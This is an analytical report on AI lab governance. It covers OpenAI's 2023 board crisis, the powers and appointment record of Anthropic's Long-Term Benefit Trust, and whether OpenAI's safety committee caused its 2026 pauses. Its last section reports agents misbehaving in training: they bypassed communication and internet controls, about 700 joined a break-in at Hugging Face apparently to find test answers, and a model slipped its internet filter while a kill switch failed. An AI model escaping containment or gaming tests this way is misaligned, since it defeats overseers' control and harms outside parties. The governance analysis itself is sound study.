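The messages in evidence also support the view that the board's power was fragile. The directors still had all their legal rights when Altman texted Murati that he and Nadella had rejected a board line-up that D'Angelo was trying to get the other directors to accept. Neither Altman nor Nadella had a vote. On Monday morning Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer that they were "close to having the board resign", and mentioned that Sutskever had signed the petition. California Insider reports that Musk's lawyer pressed Altman in court about his conditions for returning, which included a new board vetted with Nadella's approval.

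Microsoft's lawyers spent much of the trial asking witnesses to confirm that the company had not been present at various events. But Zilis recalled Nadella describing Microsoft at the time as "below them, above them, around them". Nadella also testified that he never got clarity about the alleged lack of candor and called the dismissal "amateur city", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. The "amateur city" remark is consistent with the board having handled the dismissal badly, but an investor who simply wanted Altman back would also criticize how the board removed him.

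The staff letter has the same weakness as evidence. Its signers objected to "the process through which you terminated Sam Altman", but people whose real motive was loyalty to Altman, or the tender offer, would have written much the same sentence, so it doesn't show that a better process would have satisfied them. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* stresses the financial motive. It argues that OpenAI had protected its mission from shareholders but not from "superstakeholders", its term for employees and partners with large stakes in a startup's future profits. Breaking down the signatures by how much stock each person held would help to separate these motives.

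The two explanations also overlap. Sutskever said that he sent his memo only to the independent directors, by a form of disappearing email, and kept it from Altman because Altman "would just find a way to make [the discussions] disappear". If he was right, the directors could not consult staff and Microsoft beforehand without giving Altman time to organize against them, so some of the bad execution was a response to fragile power. But by consulting no one, they surprised the people whose support they needed.

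On balance, the board's fragile power explains its defeat better than its poor preparation does. With better preparation, the directors might have kept Murati's support, persuaded some of the staff and lasted for weeks instead of days. But Microsoft would still have controlled much of OpenAI's computing power and been ready to hire everyone who left.

### The five conditions

The board clearly had the power to dismiss Altman. No court or investor overturned the decision, and even the review its successors commissioned found the dismissal lawful. The crisis did not test whether the board had equally clear power over a product, because the directors did not try to use that power.

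The board had been poorly informed for at least a year before the crisis. Toner testified that she learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, and that she was not surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Zilis, then a director, said the whole board had voiced extreme concern about the launch. Taylor and Summers replied in 2024 that ChatGPT had been a research project built on a model already publicly available. That makes the omission less alarming for safety, but it doesn't explain why nobody told the directors. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure relied on the leadership to keep the board informed, and that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

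The board eventually got better information from Murati and Sutskever, two executives with grievances of their own. The directors were in the position of the uninformed superior in Aghion and Tirole's model, and could stop relying on Altman for information only by relying on other subordinates.

The board did best on the condition of willingness. Its directors risked a company worth tens of billions of dollars, contrary to the common prediction that members of such boards will always give in to money. Executives told them that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return. Sutskever recalled Toner answering that OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with the mission. He also said the board discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership, until Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

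But that willingness depended on who happened to be on the board. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year but thought it was not feasible until several departures left a majority who were not obviously friendly with Altman. The board's membership could soon have changed again. According to OODA Loop, Altman had tried to have Toner removed after she co-wrote a paper that criticized OpenAI's safety practices. Sutskever said he had at one point supported asking her to leave.

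Of the four who voted for the dismissal, only Sutskever held equity, and only he joined the staff's revolt. Heath (2026) reports in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* that he held $4 billion of vested shares at the time. This fits the theory that overseers should have no financial stake. But Sutskever testified that he was not worried about his shares and had not wanted the company destroyed. He was also a co-founder whose colleagues were threatening to leave, so his reversal alone can't show why he changed sides.

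The board's governance mechanism failed the test of durability. The three independent directors still outnumbered Sutskever after he changed sides, so the voting rules didn't force them to yield. They yielded because nearly all of OpenAI's employees were threatening to leave.

The last condition is effect, and here the results look worse than if the board had done nothing. Fried and Reiter (2026) call the outcome "double trouble" in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, because the directors endangered the investors and also set back their own mission. Most of the directors who had acted left the board, and several of the most safety-minded researchers later left OpenAI, some to start possible competitors. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience". OpenAI told her at the end of 2024 that it was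 dissolving her team, which studied the risks of highly capable AI.

It is hard to say how much of this the dismissal caused. Campbell also described a gradual shift from research to products during her years at the company, and safety staff might have left anyway. If Altman had succeeded in removing Toner, the board could have lost its independent majority without a public fight. There were also some gains, as OpenAI announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline and a stronger conflict-of-interest policy along with the review's findings. No public evidence connects either to a safer decision about a model.

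### Was the board's power real?

A defender of the old structure can point out that a powerless board would never have removed Altman. The board kept him out of the company for four days, against the wishes of OpenAI's largest investor. He had to negotiate his return, and the settlement kept him off the board for almost four months, left one of his opponents on it and subjected him to an outside investigation. Directors of a successful startup ordinarily don't achieve that much, and OpenAI's directors did so because the charter gave them bargaining power.

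This argument is right about the dismissal, and critics who call the board a façade have to explain why it acted at all. But the dismissal does not show that the mechanism worked. A calculation with invented numbers shows how the dismissal and its reversal bear on three hypotheses: that the mechanism works, that the board's members are independent but their decisions do not last, and that the board is a façade.

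| | Works | Independent but fragile | Hollow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Chance that it fires the chief executive over such grievances | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Belief after the dismissal | 48% | 48% | 5% |
| Chance that the dismissal then collapses within a week | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Belief after the collapse | 10% | 82% | 8% |

The dismissal nearly rules out a hollow board, but its collapse is strong evidence against a working one. An observer who considered only these two possibilities, and began with a 50% probability that the board worked, would end at 56% and conclude that the crisis had taught her almost nothing.

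The result depends on how easily a badly handled dismissal could have caused even a working mechanism to fail. Someone who blames bad execution might raise a working mechanism's chance of collapse from 0.10 to 0.40. The probability that the mechanism works would then be 31%, about where it started, and the probability that it was fragile would be 63%. On these figures, anyone defending the old structure has to argue that almost any board would have failed after so poor a start.

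The crisis may also have weakened the board's power to dismiss executives. Before November 2023, an executive considering withholding information from the directors had some reason to fear dismissal. Afterwards, everyone knew that the staff would support Altman and that Microsoft would hire them. A later board with the same legal rights would have found it harder to make that threat credible. OpenAI has since restructured and given a safety committee explicit authority over releases, so the old board's record is only partial evidence about the present arrangement.

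### How far the lesson extends

Staff can punish a governance body only under certain conditions. An employee who resigns alone gives up pay, stock and colleagues, and the company can usually replace her. Nadella's offer removed most of those losses, because anyone who left could expect to keep the same colleagues and boss. Signing a letter was also less risky than resigning, and each new signature made it safer for the next person to sign. Nobody knows how many would have gone to Microsoft, but the threat could work as long as the directors believed enough of them would.

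Leading AI labs share much of this exposure because they depend on scarce researchers, paid partly in stock, and on a few suppliers of capital and computing power. Any trust, board or committee at such a lab has to expect that people who lose money from its decision can threaten to leave or stop funding the company. The threat is most serious when a rival or partner can hire a whole team at once, and weaker when staff disagree about whether the decision was right.

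The crisis also tested a severe decision. Firing a popular chief executive suddenly threatened employees' jobs and savings. Delaying a model by three weeks would affect them much less, and some of the engineers may want the delay. The crisis is therefore poor evidence about modest uses of a safety body's power, but much better evidence about what would happen if the body held back a lab's main product for months or removed executives who refused to comply.

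Several features were peculiar to this board. Four people could dismiss the chief executive, and one of them worked for him. They publicly explained the decision in one vague sentence, and their chosen successor would not defend them. The tender offer gave staff an immediate reason to want stability. A body that prepared a successor, documented its case and explained its decision on the first day would be more likely to succeed, although its preparations would be harder to keep secret.

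Fried and Reiter find only one close precedent, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought it in 2000, the contract gave independent directors authority over the brand's social mission. In July 2021 they announced, over Unilever's objections, that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli distributor's license. Boycotts, lawsuits and divestment by several American states followed. In 2022, despite the directors' decision, Unilever enabled the distributor to keep selling the ice cream permanently. Fried served as an expert witness in an arbitration related to one of the disputes that the paper discusses.

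In both cases, people with legal authority used it openly against the interests of those who financed the business, and their decision did not last. The causes differed, because the Ben & Jerry's directors lost to a parent company and OpenAI's board lost to its own staff. Fried and Reiter conclude that guardians who answer to nobody may do too much as well as too little. They also expect few companies to adopt such arrangements by choice, and suggest that this risk explains why Anthropic let a large enough majority of its stockholders override its trust.

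However, two public failures are a small and biased sample. Fried and Reiter themselves say that the Ben & Jerry's directors and Unilever settled their conflicts privately for about two decades before 2021. The directors may have won some of those conflicts without outsiders hearing about it.

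## What powers does Anthropic's trust have, and has it used them?

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust choose directors, who then oversee the chief executive, whereas OpenAI's old board could dismiss its chief executive directly. Nobody has publicly reported that the trustees removed a director or overruled management, so outsiders have no crisis to study. They do have the dates when people joined and left, a few second-hand accounts of what the trustees do, and the trust's terms, many of which became public only when the company prepared to sell shares in October 2026.

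### What each share can do

The trust's single Class T share lets it choose and remove directors but gives it no other stockholder vote and no claim on profits, according to the registration statement Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports, based on the final prospectus from November, that the trust fills four of the seven board seats and the general stockholder vote fills the other three.

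The founders' Class F share keeps its 50.1% of that general vote however many ordinary shares the company issues. Lichtenberg explains that if most of the founders cannot agree, the share votes in the same proportions as the public's shares. Public stockholders can therefore decide a vote only when the founders are split. The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. The Class T share has no expiry date.

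In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* revealed a new plan to give the founders extra votes. It cited two people familiar with the plan and described its purpose as insulating the founders from outside shareholders. The employees' Class E shares carry votes only on limited matters, but staff can also make the final decision on one of the trust's choices of director.

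These shares don't give the trustees a vote on whether to release a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the registration statement denies them authority over daily management and strategy. But a Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), described the trust as able to block important decisions.

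Both descriptions could be right if the trust blocks decisions through its directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), found that the charter in force before the listing required Anthropic to notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the shares. The writer presumed that the notice exists so that the trust's directors can stop the action. The trust can block an action this way only if those directors agree with the trustees or the trustees have time to replace them.

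### Who can block whom

If the trustees believe management is about to release a dangerous model, they can first try to persuade the directors they elected. If four directors agree, those directors can order management to wait and can replace a chief executive who refuses. If the directors side with management, the trustees can remove them and elect others.

The trust has only conditional control over one of its four board seats, held by the "designated" director, according to a TechCrunch report on the filing relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). When the trust names this director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and send the question to a staff vote. If the staff back the committee, the appointment or removal fails. The trust therefore has unconditional control of only three seats, the same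 number as the founders.

| Action | Who can block it |
|---|---|
| The trust elects or removes one of its three other directors | Nobody, on the reported terms |
| The trust names the designated director, or removes that director without cause | The nominating committee, if staff then vote its way |
| The trustees appoint a new trustee | Nobody, though they must notify the nominating committee in advance |
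| The founders elect the other three directors | Nobody, while most of the founders agree |
| Public stockholders pass a resolution | The founders |
| Management releases a model | A majority of the board |

The nominating committee is less independent than such committees usually are. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires independent directors to handle nominations, but it exempts "controlled" companies. According to a Reuters report, KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic counts as controlled because the trust has power over the board. The company used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and a co-founder, on the committee, which can challenge the trust.

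How much this matters depends on who else is on the committee. If most members are directors the trust elected, the committee may seldom refuse the trust anything. The committee also needs the staff's agreement to prevail.

TechCrunch's report compares the staff vote to the revolt that brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI, and suggests that Anthropic has written this kind of employee power into its structure. There is a good argument for this. Employees who strongly oppose a governance body can threaten to leave even without a vote, but a formal vote gives trustees a chance to make their case, which OpenAI's board never had. If the trustees win, management will find it much harder to claim that staff support management's side.

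But the trust is most likely to lose the vote when it most needs to win. Many employees own stock, and they can now see its price change every day. In a dispute over the deciding seat, the four trustees, who are outsiders, would probably be asking employees to side with them against founders the employees know and admire.

### Changing or ending the trust

The trust began with a failsafe that let a large enough majority of stockholders change it without the trustees' consent. Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who helped design the trust, wrote in 2023 that the required majority would rise as the trust gained more seats. They presented the trust as an experiment, and investors could limit their losses if it went wrong. Fortune (2026) called the failsafe a "kill switch" and reported that a paper by Harvard's Jesse Fried argues that it makes Anthropic's structure better than OpenAI's.

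The lawyers did not give the thresholds. Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote about AI companies' safety practices, obtained the company's charter from the State of Delaware and published the figures in AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. At first, holders of 75% of the voting power could change the trust. The threshold later rose to 85%, in November 2025 according to Longterm Wiki (2026), a reference site. Both versions of the charter also allowed changes by a second route that depended on the founders' own shares. In the later version, this route required 75% of the founders' voting stock. Some of the people the trust oversees therefore had a special role in deciding whether to change its powers.

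By October 2026 the terms had changed again. The charter that loops examined had no provision for stockholders to override the trust, and it required the trust's consent to convert the Class T share into ordinary stock. loops concluded that any means of dissolving the trust must be in the trust agreement, a separate document that was not public.

The registration statement then disclosed more about how the trust can end, which TechCrunch's report discusses together with the end of founder control. The founders can give up control ten years after the listing. From then on, the trust lasts until 85% of ordinary stockholders vote to end it, or until it decides to withdraw and the board approves. Mowshowitz reads the structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. This is compatible with the 85% rule if his reading describes the present and the rule applies after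 the founders leave. Stokel-Walker described changing the structure as very difficult because several parties would have to agree.

An 85% vote would be hard to win even if most investors wanted the trust gone. The expected valuation of $1.5 trillion implies about 18 billion shares at the $83 price that Anthropic (2026) set on 18 November. Amazon, Google and Anthropic's own charitable fund hold about a third of them, in a class that normally has no vote, which leaves about 12 billion ordinary shares. The seven founders have about 240 million each, or 1.7 billion in all, which is about 14% of the ordinary shares. If the 85% applies to all ordinary shares, the founders plus another 1% could block the vote, and the many small investors who never vote would in effect be voting no.

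The founders' stake will shrink, since each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but for now outside investors pose little threat to the trust's existence. If Mowshowitz is right, a joint decision by the founders and staff is a larger threat.

### Who can go to court

According to Reuters, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose even if the Class T share passed from the trust to someone with no commitment to that purpose. But it would be hard to find someone to enforce those provisions.

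Only stockholders can sue over the directors' duty to balance profit with the public benefit. Before the company listed its shares, they needed a 2% stake, which was worth about $19 billion when investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. Now they need only $2 million of stock, or about 24,000 shares at the offer price. Many more investors can therefore sue than could a year ago, including pension funds and wealthy individuals who care about AI risk, as well as investors who think the directors care too much about it. The trust does not seem to qualify, since it owns a single share with no economic value. Members of the public still cannot sue the directors or the trustees.

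### Was the trust powerless?

Stein-Perlman had already raised the secrecy problem in 2024, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Anthropic had not published the trust's terms, and what it had said implied that stockholders could overrule, modify or abolish the trust. He argued that the company had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything its stockholders disliked. He worried that someone who read the agreement might see at once that the trust had no real power.

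He separated this from his broader concern that a trust with good documents could still lose to people with enormous sums at stake, as he thought OpenAI's experience had shown. After reading the charter, he wrote that the thresholds were the only new information of even moderate importance and that his concerns "all still stand in some form". He counted it as a small point in the trust's favor that he found nothing alarming.

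The 2026 disclosures answer much of his narrower worry. Four seats out of seven is a real power, and outside investors cannot easily take it away. The prospectus is also better evidence than a company's blog post, because investors can sue over false statements in it. But the disclosures also show that undisclosed terms could have mattered. In early October, loops pointed out that the trust appeared to be a party to a voting agreement, also unpublished, which might oblige it to choose directors in certain ways. Three weeks later, the registration statement revealed the check on the designated director. The check may already have been in that agreement, or Anthropic may have added it for the listing.

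The trust agreement was still secret on 22 October, according to the Wall Street Journal, and it is unclear whether Anthropic has published the full text since. A summary in a prospectus can leave out details that decide a dispute, such as how many trustees make a quorum, what counts as cause for removing a director, or how fast a staff vote must take place. Such an agreement can be published, as the trust that funds Meta's Oversight Board has done (Oversight Board, 2026). Its agreement includes clauses on how trustees may vote, sign contracts and make changes to the company beneath them. Unlike Anthropic's trust agreement, company charters are available from Delaware on request. Willison (2026) used copies that Stein-Perlman had shared to show that Anthropic reworded its public benefit purpose after 2021.

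His broader concern remains. No document can show that the trustees would use their powers against the founders, or that their decision would last.

### Appointments and vacancies

The record of appointments is the best public evidence of what the trustees have done. Anthropic announced in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) that five trustees would serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The share of the board they could appoint would grow over time and as the company raised money, reaching a majority within four years.

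| Date | Board of directors | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | | Anthropic names Jason Matheny, Kanika Bahl, Neil Buddy Shah, Paul Christiano and Zach Robinson as trustees |
| December 2023 | | Matheny leaves |
| April 2024 | | Christiano leaves |
| May 2024 | The trust appoints Jay Kreps | |
| May 2025 | The trust appoints Reed Hastings | |
| June 2025 | | Richard Fontaine joins |
| January 2026 | | Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joins |
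| February 2026 | Chris Liddell joins, apparently as the trust's choice | |
| April 2026 | The trust appoints Vas Narasimhan, giving it four of seven directors | |
| May 2026 | Kreps resigns | |
| July 2026 | | Ben Bernanke joins |
| August 2026 | | Cuéllar leaves to become an Anthropic executive |
| October 2026 | Kreps's seat is still empty | Christopher Stubbs joins, leaving one vacancy |

Anthropic had promised that the trust would elect a majority of the board by September 2027. In 2026, the business ethicist Ewan Kingston asked whether it really does, and answered "Kinda." The trust reached a majority in April 2026, seventeen months before the deadline. But the charter also tied the trust's seats to fundraising. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes a milestone of $6 billion, and Longterm Wiki dates the final step to November 2024. If that date is right, the trustees waited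 seventeen months to use their power to elect a majority.

Such a delay can be innocent, since good directors are hard to recruit and trustees who were content with the company had no need to hurry. Still, anyone who relied on the trust in 2025 was relying on a board majority it had not yet appointed.

The majority lasted about a month. Kreps then resigned, presumably because of a conflict of interest, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by others. The charter then in force gave the chief executive, Dario Amodei, an extra vote to break ties. So for at least five months, while Anthropic prepared its listing and gave its founders control of the general vote, the directors not chosen by the trust could have won a vote that split along those lines. No such split is known, and the trust's directors may have supported every decision. The trustees had the right to fill the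 empty seat throughout this period.

Two of the trust's own five seats were vacant before Chris Stubbs joined (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Shah, the chair, is the only founding trustee who remains. At least five trustees have left in about three years, or roughly one departure per seat every three years. In the research on central banks, governors in industrial countries left no more than once every five years. The comparison is loose, because trustees are part-time and several had good reasons to leave. Christiano, for example, went to work on AI safety for the American government.

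Cuéllar's departure matters more because he left after about seven months as a trustee to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The trust's rules bar trustees from having a financial stake in the company while they serve, but apparently don't stop them from taking a well-paid job there afterwards. A trustee who hopes for such a job has a reason to stay on good terms with the people he oversees. There is no evidence that Cuéllar acted on this motive, and the company may simply have wanted a former judge with foreign affairs experience. Bank regulators and defense ministries often make officials wait a year or two before joining a company they supervised, and a similar rule for trustees would remove the doubt with few drawbacks.

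One-year terms add to the problem. Trustees can serve any number of terms, but a troublesome trustee needs her colleagues to reappoint her within a year. Because that decision is theirs, the founders cannot remove her themselves. But the founders helped choose the first trustees, and each group of trustees has chosen the next. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in this could either help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence.

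### What the trustees know and advise

According to the Financial Times, the trustees get information through meetings and advance notice of launches, and they advised on a limited release of Mythos, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The report of that advice is the closest thing to public evidence that the trust has taken part in a decision about a particular model.

The newspaper's sources were unnamed, but that alone is no reason to dismiss them. The Information also relied on unnamed people when it reported the founders' extra votes, and the registration statement confirmed its story two months later. Those people, however, were describing a document that would soon be public, so a false story would have embarrassed the reporters. No future filing will show what the trustees said about Mythos. Few people could know what they said, and most of those who could are trustees, directors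 or executives, who all benefit if the trust appears to be active.

The report is also compatible with a trust that has no real influence. Management may have already decided on a limited release before asking the trustees for their views. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of seeing a report like this is 50% if the trust works and 30% if it doesn't. Someone who initially thought there was a 30% chance that the trust works would then raise that estimate to 42%. A dated memo showing that management had planned a general release and changed its mind after the trustees objected would be much stronger evidence that the trust works.

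Trustees also need enough expertise to understand what they are told. In 2023, Anthropic described the trust as having expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Its current members are Shah, who runs a global health organization; Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on defense and technology. Christiano had made a career in AI safety, but none of the current members has. Mowshowitz judged that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

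These choices have some merit. Anthropic (2026) emphasized Bernanke's experience of steering an institution through the 2008 financial crisis, and someone who has made unpopular decisions under pressure may do so again. Several trustees also have reputations that do not depend on Anthropic. Two of the trust's directors, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the board's safety and risk committee. Anthropic said Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows an industry in which companies must prove that a product is safe before they sell it. But people without technical knowledge of AI have to rely on the company's staff to interpret test results.

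The trustees seldom speak in public. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company plans to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the trust. Praise there would be weak evidence, since both satisfied trustees and trustees who had given up would write it. Open disagreement with management would be much stronger evidence that the trustees are willing to object.

### The company's case

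Anthropic says the trust exists for rare, extreme events in which safety and commercial success conflict badly, and that it influences them through the directors it has already chosen. In the company's view, the two goals agree in most daily decisions, which ordinary managers should make. This account fits the registration statement, which says the trust has no authority over daily management. It also fits the lack of any known intervention, since a working trust would usually have no interventions to show if such conflicts are rare.

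This is a reasonable design. Part-time trustees would be bad at judging every launch, and a company whose trustees interfered constantly would have trouble hiring a good chief executive. People may also take trustees more seriously if the trustees save their authority for important matters.

The vacancies count against the trust, however, because a body meant for emergencies has to be ready for one. If an extreme event had come in September 2026, only three of the five trustee seats would have been filled, and the trust's directors would have held half of the filled seats on the board. The trustees could have elected another director, perhaps within days if they had a candidate ready. But if the empty board seat was the designated one, the nominating committee could have put the trustees' choice to a staff vote, and the model might have been on sale before the votes were counted.

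Any decision the trust makes also has to last while the company owes money. Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, so it could pay those bills even if a delay cut its revenue for some months, but it might not be able to keep paying through a delay of several years. Suppliers including Google and Broadcom also have contractual rights over financing or unpaid rent, although Zinner notes that there is no evidence that any supplier has used such rights to pressure Anthropic.

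### Which evidence separates a working trust from a hollow one?

A working trust and a hollow one would have left fairly similar records so far. The probabilities below are illustrative.

| What happened | Chance if the trust works | Chance if it is hollow | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trust's directors became a majority before the public deadline | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.3 |
| One of their seats then stayed empty for five months or more | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.6 |
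| A serving trustee left for a job at the company | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Unnamed sources described the trustees' advice on a model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1.7 |
| Nobody reported a removal or a refusal in three years | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.9 |

If the five items are independent, they lower a 30% belief that the trust works to about 20%. A reader who sees nothing wrong in Cuéllar's move would give it a ratio of 1 and end at 33%. The record therefore leaves most people's belief roughly unchanged, and their view of Cuéllar's move can determine whether the record counts for or against the trust.

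The calculation also leaves out the possibility that the founders would be cautious without the trust. Their new share of control makes this harder to rule out, because they elect three directors, two of them run the company, and they can keep control of the general vote as long as three of them stay. If Anthropic holds back a model in the next few years, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the trust influenced the decision. Its influence should be easier to see after the founders leave, when Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company.

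Some evidence could distinguish the explanations sooner. The trustees might decline to re-elect a director whom the founders wanted to keep, or insist on a designated director after the nominating committee refused, and win the staff vote. A hollow trust would be unlikely to do either, and cautious founders would make both unnecessary.

The most useful evidence may already exist in the records of how Anthropic rewrote its charter before the listing. The founders were about to gain control of the general vote, so the trustees had an interest in the terms. If the check on the designated director was new, the trustees either agreed to give up some of their power or failed to prevent its loss. They may have obtained something in return, such as a share that never expires or an 85% threshold for ending the trust. Drafts of the charter with the trustees' comments would show whether they bargained,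 what they asked for and what they got. This would be a better test of their willingness to oppose management than their advice on a release that management may have wanted to limit anyway, because the charter negotiation was with the founders and concerned the trust's own power.

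## When a lab pauses or withholds a model, was its safety committee the cause?

OpenAI's record, unlike Anthropic's, includes a series of dated occasions when the company held back while one of its governance bodies had an explicit right to make it do so. In 2026 OpenAI twice stopped parts of its training, and in September it withheld a new model. OpenAI rarely credits its Safety and Security Committee in its announcements of such decisions, though someone who knows that the committee can halt a release might assume it was responsible.

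### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

Before October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit controlled a limited liability company and capped what its investors could earn. That month's restructuring turned the company into OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and removed the cap. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured when they allowed the restructuring. California's are in its memorandum with OpenAI, and Delaware's are in a "Statement of No Objection".

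Several of the terms give officials a continuing role. The OpenAI Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for the company or weaker rights for its own shares. Leaders of both organizations must meet the attorney general's office regularly, and the attorney general may hire experts at the Foundation's expense. Independent central banks seem to do best when someone outside will defend them, and the officials' continuing role means they might do the same for the committee.

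The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company, but it has mostly appointed its own directors. For most of the first year, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the company's board. In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer. In September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust. Stokel-Walker reports that Christiano attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer.

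The Foundation also has money at stake. Not For Private Gain puts the value of its shares at close to $200 billion, so a delay that hurt OpenAI's value would shrink the charity's endowment. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk v. Altman that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about research staff, but the safety committee may be slow to use its powers if the charity's leaders see safety as the company's job.

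Those powers are clearest for releases, which the memorandum lets the committee halt. The committee also oversees safety practices in "model development and deployment", but OpenAI has not published the contract behind its approval right or the board resolution that defines its authority. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the committee could order a halt to training, as OpenAI did in August and September.

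For most decisions under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, Altman or someone he designates decides, and the committee oversees. A launch can therefore be delayed because the advisory group wanted another test and Altman agreed, and the committee might hear about it at its next briefing. A launch can also be delayed because the committee refused it after Altman had approved it, and the public couldn't tell the two cases apart from the headline.

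Kolter's testimony is the only direct evidence that the committee has delayed anything. He described two formal requests for delay and said that the committee's questions had slowed other models. He also said that nobody had pushed back. That may be because management accepts the committee's authority, or because the committee has asked only for delays that management could tolerate. He testified in May 2026, before any of the pauses described below. No public source gives dates or model names for the delays the committee is known to have requested, or shows that it requested any of the later pauses, whose dates and models are public.

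### The events of 2026

The trouble began with agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that on 12 May an agent in training left a note for other agents in a software store that their test machines shared. By late May an internal team had seen agents posting messages and reaching the internet, both of which OpenAI had tried to prevent. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July.

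Within a week, about 700 agents had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, apparently to look for the answers to their test. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on its own systems on 19 July, connected it to the break-in the next day and told the public on 21 July. It then stopped running its most capable models on research machines where they could execute code or reach the internet, and let the work resume in stages.

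The next case is Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. It applied the safeguards as if Astra had reached the Critical level, though it never said that Astra definitely had.

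On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. For two weeks, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI restarted that run on 28 August, according to Not For Private Gain, and by 11 September it had launched GPT-6 Astra.

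The next pause followed another escape. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reports that on 20 September a research model found a gap in the filter that restricted its internet access, and that a kill switch failed. On 25 September, OpenAI revealed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites during the summer, and hours later it announced that it had paused training of its latest models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

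While that pause was in force, OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported on 28 September that the company had acted on concerns raised by its researchers. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorized behavior. News outlets disagreed about how final the decision was. Beaumont called it a delay, CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* said OpenAI had "chosen not to release" the model, and the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* treated the release as cancelled.

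### What the announcements say about the committee

| Restraint | Who decided, on the public account | The committee's part | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls on research after the Hugging Face incident, July | OpenAI, as "we" | Oversaw the review and received regular briefings | Whether it asked for any of the controls |
| Pause of some work on Astra, 7 August | OpenAI, after internal tests and expert assessments | Not named | When it first saw the test results |
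| Slowdown disclosed on 18 August | OpenAI, as "we" | Not named | Who ordered the pause and who approved the restart |
| Pause from 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI, as "we" | Not named in the statement that the press quoted | Whether it had to agree that the new safeguards were enough |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 28 September | OpenAI, on its researchers' concerns | Not named in Beaumont's report | The planned launch date and the advisory group's recommendation |

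The clearest references to the committee are from July, when OpenAI (2026) wrote that its review of the incident would proceed "with oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI also said it was "regularly briefing" the committee on the new controls, which by its account slowed its research. The word "briefing" suggests that management had already chosen the controls, and no document shows the committee overruling anyone.

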